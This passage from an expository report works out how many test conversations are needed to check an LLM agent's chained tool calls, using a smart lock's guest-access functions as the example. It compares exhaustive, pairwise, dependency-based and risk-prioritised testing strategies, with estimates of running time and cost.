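Feng and colleagues' method produced 19 classes for GrantGuestAccess and 12 for AddGuest. Testing the functions separately takes $19 + 12 = 31$ seed requests. Testing them as a chain, pairing every class of one with every class of the other, takes $19 \times 12 = 228$. If each pair is run with four kinds of user, such as one who gives every detail at once and one who later changes the hours, the total is $228 \times 4 = 912$ conversations. Covering the five classes of search result as well would raise the total to 4,560.

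In general, a chain of $k$ functions with $n_1, \dots, n_k$ classes and $b$ kinds of user needs

$$b \prod_{i=1}^{k} n_i \quad \text{conversations, instead of} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i \quad \text{single tests}.$$

Each further call multiplies the total. RevokeGuestAccess has only six classes, but adding it to the chain would turn 912 conversations into 5,472.

Feng and colleagues quote running times of 4.9 to 26.0 seconds per action from a 2024 test of phone agents. The estimates below assume that tests run one after another, and that a single test takes two actions and a chain takes five: a search, a question, two calls that change the lock and a final reply.

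| Tests | Conversations | Actions | At 4.9 seconds | At 26 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each function alone | 31 | 62 | 5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Every pair of classes | 228 | 1,140 | 1.6 hours | 8.2 hours |
| With four kinds of user | 912 | 4,560 | 6.2 hours | 32.9 hours |
| The same, ten runs of each | 9,120 | 45,600 | 62 hours | 329 hours |
| With five search results, one run of each | 4,560 | 22,800 | 31 hours | 165 hours |

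An agent that taps through phone screens may be faster or slower than one that calls functions, and the figures leave out the simulated user and the grader. Measured results give a rough check. Lin and colleagues needed 0.6 to 1.8 hours to create and run up to 50 tests of one kind, depending on the agent. At that rate, 912 conversations would take 11 to 33 hours, which is within the estimated range. They would also use 120 million to 1.4 billion tokens, although part of that goes to exploring the agent, which a larger test wouldn't have to repeat.

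A company can shorten the wait by running many conversations at once, but that doesn't reduce the model fees or the work of checking expected answers. If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, 912 answers take 76 hours. The consistency rules reduce this to 228 answers and 19 hours, because the four kinds of user want the same thing and should get the same result.

Some of the 228 pairs are also redundant. Six of the AddGuest classes are invalid, and a correct agent stops at those before calling GrantGuestAccess. One test for each invalid class and 19 for each of the six valid ones makes 120 tests. However, the 108 pairs this removes include requests with a fault in both the guest and the hours, where an agent might report one problem and overlook the other.

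### Pairwise testing

Software testers often use pairwise testing to avoid trying every combination. They choose a set of tests in which every value of one factor occurs at least once with every value of each other factor. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists programs that build such sets, including ACTS and PICT. The tester also states which combinations are impossible. In the study's small example, this rules out two of 36 combinations.

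The lock test has four factors, with 19, 12, 5 and 4 values. Ignoring impossible combinations, 228 conversations are enough to cover every pair, 95% fewer than the full 4,560. A smaller set can't cover every pair, because the two largest factors alone have $19 \times 12 = 228$ pairs. Pairwise testing therefore adds the search results and the kinds of user without adding conversations, but it doesn't reduce the original 228.

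The 228 conversations can miss errors that occur only when three conditions combine. For example, an agent might correctly handle a search that returns two Toms, and a user who changes the hours, but fail to use the new hours after asking which Tom the user means. There are $5 \times 4 \times 19 = 380$ combinations of search result, kind of user and GrantGuestAccess class, and 228 conversations can include at most 228 of them.

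A tester could go further and treat each of the six parameters as a separate factor, which would also catch contradictions such as an end time before the start time. But 15 of the 31 classes are invalid, so a test that drew one class for each parameter would contain about three invalid values on average. If the agent stopped at the first, the test would not show how it handles the others. It is safer to combine only valid values and introduce the invalid and underspecified classes one at a time, though this leaves requests with two faults untested.

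### Following the dependencies

The lock's toolkit has 11 functions, which make 110 ordered pairs, but in most pairs neither function depends on the other. A tester can save work by testing only the chains in which one call needs something from another. Web interfaces have similar dependencies. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, describes tests of these interfaces as coordinated sequences, because one request may need an identifier that an earlier one returned.

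The savings grow with the number of tools. *ParaAgent* (2026) maps dependencies among 50,011 tools, which form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The map contains only 43,087 links in which one tool strictly requires a value or state from another. The true number may be higher because an automatic filter had first discarded most pairs.

Drawing the map introduces errors. *Tool Graph Retriever* (2025) notes that the work grows with the square of the number of tools and that its own dependency detector has limited accuracy. *EnvFactory* (2026) first matches each tool's outputs to the other tools' inputs, then has a language model add missing links and remove false ones. It gives the example of a function that deletes all of a user's notes. Matching alone would leave this function unconnected because it takes no input and returns no output. Matching could also miss a switch for the lock's remote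 access, because no other call takes a value from it.

A language model can write the tests from a map of which functions depend on one another. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) has a model pick three interdependent functions and write a natural request that needs all of them without naming any. *SAP* (2026), which produces training conversations, plans the calls, declares a source for every argument, runs the calls and only then writes the user's messages. This order is especially suitable for a provenance test because the tester knows in advance where each value should come from.

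A map of tools isn't enough, because the agents that Hwang and colleagues tested often failed even when they knew the correct next tool. The map helps select promising chains, but the difficulty still has to come from the classes of requests and results.

Testing more of the points where an agent should check something before proceeding hasn't yet been shown to find more errors. Lin and colleagues mapped each agent's behavior from conversations alone and used the map to write up to 50 tests of such points. These tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct points per agent, compared with 28.0 to 36.2 for tests that disturbed a randomly chosen turn. Across the four agents, the map-based tests found an average of 8.6 confirmed faults in each repetition, and the random-turn tests found 7.8. With so few faults, the difference could easily be chance.

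### Which tests should run first?

Feng and colleagues rank reworded requests by how likely they are to cause an error, but this brings only a modest benefit over a simpler search. On underspecified requests, their full method reduced the average number of runs before the first failure by up to 12%. Ranking also favors requests with confusing language, so in a chain of calls it would give low priority to a clear request whose search returns two people named Tom.

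Another approach is to first check the calls that could do the most harm. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rate reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending or updating as high, and deleting or canceling as critical. One of the lock errors Feng and colleagues report shows why this order makes sense. A user asked for weekly access for a guest, which the lock doesn't support, and the agent granted permanent access. Catching that error is more important than catching misspelled names, however many there are.

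Testing only the risky calls would leave out the low-risk search that returned the wrong Tom. The tester should instead start from a risky call and work backward through everything it depends on. This would miss errors in low-risk functions that no risky call depends on, which is probably acceptable for a lock.

A tester could combine these methods by running the 228 pairwise conversations once, then repeating the 20 most worrying ones ten times each. That makes 428 conversations, or roughly 3 to 16 hours on the assumptions above. Running all 4,560 ten times would take between 13 and 69 days. The main risk of the shorter plan is missing an intermittent error. If an agent picks the wrong Tom in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the mistake.

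### Testing without the record of calls

Testers can still find faults by reading only the conversation. Lin and colleagues found real faults this way, including a retail agent that revealed another customer's city and ZIP code. They also planted faults to measure what such a tester misses. On average, the tests caught 28 of 32 agents with an altered policy rule, but only 17 of 29 with a tool that returned or wrote wrong data. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool's wrong value and worked out the right one, which hid the fault.

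The planted faults were all ones that could affect the conversation. If a tool silently changes the amount of a refund, the change doesn't show up in the agent's messages, so testing through the chat window can't find it. The method also treats the prices and statuses the agent stated during exploration as correct, so an agent that was wrong from the start would pass later tests by repeating its mistake.

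With read access to the final database, the tester could confirm that the right Tom has the right hour, even without seeing the calls. But the tester still couldn't tell whether the agent knew which Tom the user meant or guessed correctly between two, or whether the door stood open for ten minutes during the chain of calls.
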